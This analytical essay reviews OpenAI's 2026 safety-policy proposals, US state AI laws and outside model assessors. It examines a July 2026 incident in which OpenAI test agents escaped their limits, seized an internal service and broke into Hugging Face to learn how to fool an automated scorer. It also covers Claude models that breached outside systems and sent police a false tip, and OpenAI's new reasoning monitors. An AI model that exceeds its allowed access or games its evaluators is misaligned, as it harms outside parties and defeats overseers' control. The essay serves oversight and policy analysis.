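OpenAI put audits and incident reports in the part on binding law, with "enforceable consequences" for companies that fail to comply. This was a change from November 2025, when it saw little role for legislation. But CAISI could only recommend changes to a model, not block its release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

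The June incident duty is narrower than the April idea because it leaves out near misses and refers to deployed models. In July, during a test, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times. It isn't clear that the June wording would have covered that break-in. By September, OpenAI wanted companies to notify outsiders whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing.

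The resilience chapter is much looser. OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that labs can share information about threats, a ban on unevaluated frontier models on federal devices, and investment in AI-enabled defense against biological and cyber attacks. It also asks for tighter export controls on chips because it considers American leadership in computing power a safety strategy. Those controls may be good policy, but including them stretches resilience to cover staying ahead of China. At the end of the chapter, OpenAI asks agencies to examine the "feasibility, costs, benefits, and implementation challenges" of the trust stack and the playbooks.

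By June OpenAI had named an institution to evaluate models, a schedule for audits and a type of incident to report. It still hadn't said who would write a containment playbook, what would trigger its use, who would lead the response or how much any of it would cost. It also hadn't proposed a clear counterpart to the emergency response teams in the November post. A feasibility study is a reasonable first step for an untested idea, but a modest one for something OpenAI had called essential.

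Mowshowitz, who had criticized the original announcement, was pleasantly surprised by the blueprint as a whole. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he called it "highly reasonable" and a serious starting point. He wrote only a few lines about the resilience chapter, calling it a "grab bag" of good things and much of it "rather vague".

Mowshowitz was mainly concerned about the trade at the center of the proposal, in which Congress would pass the federal law and override state laws on the same frontier risks. He feared that legislators would further weaken already weak state bills, that the federal government might enforce the resulting law selectively or not at all, and that states would by then have lost the power to do better. He also thought million-dollar fines were far too small for companies of this size. Penalties matter for resilience too, because incident reports are useful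 only if companies file them.

### Did OpenAI's position change?

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and said Congress should act before it adjourned. He said OpenAI would keep supporting state laws until then. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) cited OpenAI's support for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and endorsed four more California bills. He admitted that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of these in the past and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

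One of the four, AB 1864, is a good example of a resilience law. It would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to follow federal screening standards. This would hinder an attacker no matter which AI model gave the advice. Two others deal with the independence and quality of AI auditors, and the fourth with chatbots for children.

These endorsements make it hard to accuse OpenAI of outright "regulatory nihilism", because a company avoiding all regulation wouldn't ask for outside audits and penalties. The legislature had already passed the four bills, so OpenAI took none of the risk of getting them through. But they still needed the governor's signature, and SB 1047 had failed at that stage, with OpenAI lobbying against it.

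The complaint about consistency still has some force. Calvin has accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, a law it now says it supports. Lehane, whom Goldman described as a force behind Leading the Future, didn't mention the committee in his September post. It is reasonable to change one's mind as the evidence changes, and Lehane gave a reason. But if OpenAI's executives stopped funding campaigns against the sponsors of such laws, that would be better evidence of a change than another endorsement.

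### Does resilience take the place of alignment?

Zaremba wrote in June that OpenAI's early team had believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still calls alignment "critical", but "only one part of the puzzle". His pandemic example from the livestream shows why. The essay keeps alignment research in the program, so it gives little support to the claim that OpenAI has replaced alignment with resilience.

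In practice, money and attention may flow to problems with visible results, such as faster outbreak detection, while alignment remains hard to measure and easy to postpone. The foundation's late start on model safety fits that concern, though a vacancy is weak evidence. Better defenses could also make labs more willing to take risks, which current defenses don't justify. SecureBio's grant, for instance, might help detect an engineered pandemic eleven days sooner, but that is far too little to make a model safe if it could help start one.

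In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI by securing infrastructure, stopping rogue agents in real time and inventing new protective measures (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this "must not" become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously.

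Pachocki's caveat deserves as much weight as his argument, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that every frontier lab can say it needs a stronger model to defend against the others. Each new model then becomes part of what the others must defend against. To prevent that, the labs would need a rule for when to stop. Lehane made some progress by writing that OpenAI should put safety ahead of capability growth when it can't have both, and by calling for shared standards on when to slow or stop, but he didn't say where the limit should be.

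Pachocki's argument also makes alignment more important, since he specified that the defensive AI must be "aligned". A system that guards power grids and acts against rogue agents in real time needs wide access and little supervision. If it has the wrong goals, it could use that access to attack the systems it was installed to protect.

Many defenses don't need a smarter model. SecureBio expects most of its speed to come from logistics and automation. Clean indoor air and protective equipment need factories and buyers. In the PHP2Shell case, the slow part was agreeing on a fix and getting it to server owners. More capable AI might well help with some of this, but much of Zaremba's own list could go ahead even if OpenAI slowed down.

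## How much of this ecosystem exists, and how did it work in the incidents of 2026?

As of December 2026, large AI developers in the United States must publish safety frameworks and report the most serious incidents, and a few outside assessors work inside the labs. The ecosystem's weakest part is emergency capacity, because no government appears to have tested a plan for a dangerous AI system that its developer can't stop. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week.

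| Function | Who does it | Is it mandatory? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Labs write safety frameworks; CAISI tests models | Publishing a framework is, under state law; CAISI testing isn't | A minimum level of safety that every lab must meet |
| Monitoring | Labs, with some outside assessors | Outside assessors aren't | Access that the lab can't limit |
| Incident response | Labs, which report to state agencies | Yes, for the gravest incidents | Reports of near misses, and a clear duty to warn victims |
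| Emergency capacity | Labs, police and cybersecurity agencies | No | A tested plan for an AI system that its developer can't stop |

### Standards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with the labs and can't block a release. By early December, Congress had not enacted the mandatory evaluation that OpenAI proposed in June.

The binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" these risks (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*), so each company largely sets its own standard. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation,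 including for breaking its own framework, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The fines give the frameworks some force, but a company that commits to little can easily comply with its own framework.

Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Illinois will also be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but someone else has to decide whether the promises are strict enough.

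### Monitoring

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research and METR test models for dangerous abilities and behavior, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to study what happens inside them. OpenAI wrote in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A month earlier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

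Working inside a lab is better than testing a finished product from outside, because some of the most worrying behavior comes from models the lab never releases. But the labs invited these assessors, and no law requires a lab to replace one who leaves.

SB 53 applies to unreleased models in one way. It requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, as the office explains on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The developers write these assessments themselves, and the public can't request them.

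### Incident reporting

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a normal deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

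An incident report to California can be short, but it must give the date, describe the incident and state whether it was associated with a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state can share them with legislators, the governor and federal agencies. The state's first summary for a wider audience is due in 2027, CalMatters (2025) reported.

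Some secrecy makes sense, as it did before the PHP2Shell patch. But SB 53 doesn't set up anything like the banks' information-sharing center to warn other labs, which may be about to run the same kind of test.

### Emergency capacity

Stopping a stolen or open-weight model could require cloud companies, police and several governments to act together.

The closest public rehearsal appears to be a pair of exercises in 2024 in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had officials and companies talk through imagined security incidents involving AI. CISA then published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a guide to voluntarily sharing information, mainly about attacks on AI systems. The playbook doesn't cover who could order a cloud company to stop running a dangerous model.

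Governments may have secret plans. However, a plan that the cloud companies had never seen would be hard to carry out in a hurry.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models went beyond the limits of the test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 700 AI agents, each running separately on its own task, took part in the attack.

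OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in a cybersecurity test, but they advised that it could continue, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, fixed the known problems and resumed cybersecurity testing two days later.

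The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which advised users to replace their access tokens and reported that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an AI system but did not know whose it was.

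The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity inside its network, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. When they warned Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of these credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

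OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but it didn't understand until about eight weeks after the first warning. The parts of the response drawn from ordinary cybersecurity worked fairly well. Hugging Face caught the intruder, and OpenAI privately reported the flaws in the internal service to the company that makes it. By 27 July security chiefs had published their own *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

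OpenAI's main failure was to blame the surrounding software when agents ignored their limits. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests. An emergency team can't help if the people who see the first signs don't recognize an emergency. The leaders who handled the 5 July problem didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen such messages in May.

When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. This problem is a good argument for approving defenders in advance, and OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its program for vetted security teams.

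### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the main model involved, which it had never meant to release. It also paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold.

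OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests. The most severe alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

The 30-minute rule has a trigger, a deadline and a default action, which makes it more specific than anything in OpenAI's proposals for society as a whole. But it works only because OpenAI controls the computers.

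OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior. But it had similar monitors before July and hadn't run them on these tests, so the failure was partly that it didn't use tools it already had.

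### Would the reporting laws have helped?

If OpenAI counted from 20 July, a report to California would have been due on 4 August, but the company may not have had to file one. A critical safety incident under SB 53 generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nothing suggests that the Hugging Face break-in caused any of these.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It exempts tests designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption applies. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are confidential.

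New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have solved the main problem either, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed or understood. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to explain the July outage to an outside expert, the expert might have asked why agents were sending each other messages and whether it was safe to restart the tests two days later.

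### Anthropic's incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

In October Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions on real websites. In one, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip through a site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

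The false tip did far less harm than the Hugging Face break-in, but it may be a better test of monitoring. Hugging Face had a security team and could see it was under attack. A person reading police tips had little reason to suspect that one came from an AI company's test, so Anthropic was in the best position to notice. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

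### Critics of the disclosures

OpenAI did not publish its 37-page technical report until five weeks after admitting its involvement. In the meantime, its president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions about the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses.

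OpenAI wrote in its July post that its own security team had discovered the activity. It didn't mention the warnings from May and June, though it may not yet have made the connection. Even the August report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, as Forlini pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the agents departed from what OpenAI had asked of them.

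In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue". She argued that the word hides the role of a badly specified goal and of the access OpenAI gave them. She is right that OpenAI's choices mattered, but the agents also did things that nobody at OpenAI had intended.

Wijk and colleagues, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, provided the main independent check. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal test answers. This correction is useful because an agent that tries to deceive its examiners needs different safeguards from one that is only looking for answers.

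But the investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response. The investigators therefore couldn't determine why staff had let the tests continue after the earlier warnings. OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information, though the investigators wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

METR has since counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such investigations would be closer to those in aviation, but labs can still decline them.

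### Most of the new effort went to cyberdefense

Defending computers against AI-enabled attacks is different from responding when an AI system itself fails. Better security at a hospital, for example, won't help a lab decide when to stop a test. But the two overlap, as when Hugging Face needed ordinary security to stop OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI had started working on cyberdefense before the incident. In April it published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan centered on giving vetted defenders access to its more capable cybersecurity models. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, the plan also covered the security of frontier models and tracking how people use them.

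On 27 August, the day after its incident report, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies supported it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become much more common "in the coming months". They asked every organization to fix its worst weaknesses, security companies to share tools and information, governments to fund defense for essential services, and AI companies to provide access, money and practical help.

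The letter sets no deadlines and doesn't mention the Hugging Face incident. The signatories didn't promise to notify outsiders if a lab's model breaks into the outsiders' systems. The letter's most relevant request for such cases is that AI companies make agents "traceable and accountable". Hugging Face could then have learned sooner whose agents it was fighting, although agents using other people's credentials might be hard to trace.

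The security blog flyingpenguin counted 116 signatories and found no government, hospital or water utility among them. It argued that companies selling AI defenses had signed on behalf of the people who were supposed to need them. The count may be out of date, since OpenAI reported more than 150 supporters a week later. Governments also rarely sign companies' open letters. But the criticism is fair for hospitals and water utilities, because the signatories named both as likely victims.

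Security practitioners quoted by CPO Magazine (2026) raised similar concerns. Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape wanted basic protections, such as backups and secure remote access, in place before governments spent money on AI. Jake Williams of IANS Research saw an attempt to shift the story from "we screwed up" to the idea that AI break-ins are inevitable. The timing makes that suspicion understandable, but the warning could still be right. In August OpenAI also wrote that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

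John Strand of Black Hills Information Security asked why the companies didn't offer free services to towns that couldn't afford them. A week after the letter, OpenAI partly answered him with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), its $1 billion commitment to cyberdefense. OpenAI aims to use the full amount within six months, giving priority to water and electricity providers, local governments, small banks and other organizations with few security staff. The commitment covers training, technical help and subsidized access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI sets the price of that access, so $1 billion worth of it isn't equivalent to $1 billion in cash.

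Part of the program is a pilot with MS-ISAC, a center that shares threat information with thousands of state and local bodies. CISA, a federal agency, ended its funding agreement with the center's parent organization in September 2025. An AI company is therefore helping to support the kind of institution that OpenAI praised in November 2025. This help is useful, but the commitment lasts only six months, so it can't replace a permanent budget.

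In October OpenAI added a blueprint for cyber defenders. The security expert Bruce Schneier supports this general direction, arguing in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that attempts to control AI are futile and that policy should turn to defense. The argument is persuasive for attackers who use open-weight models, but much less so for the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI owned the models, ran the computers and had seen the warning signs.
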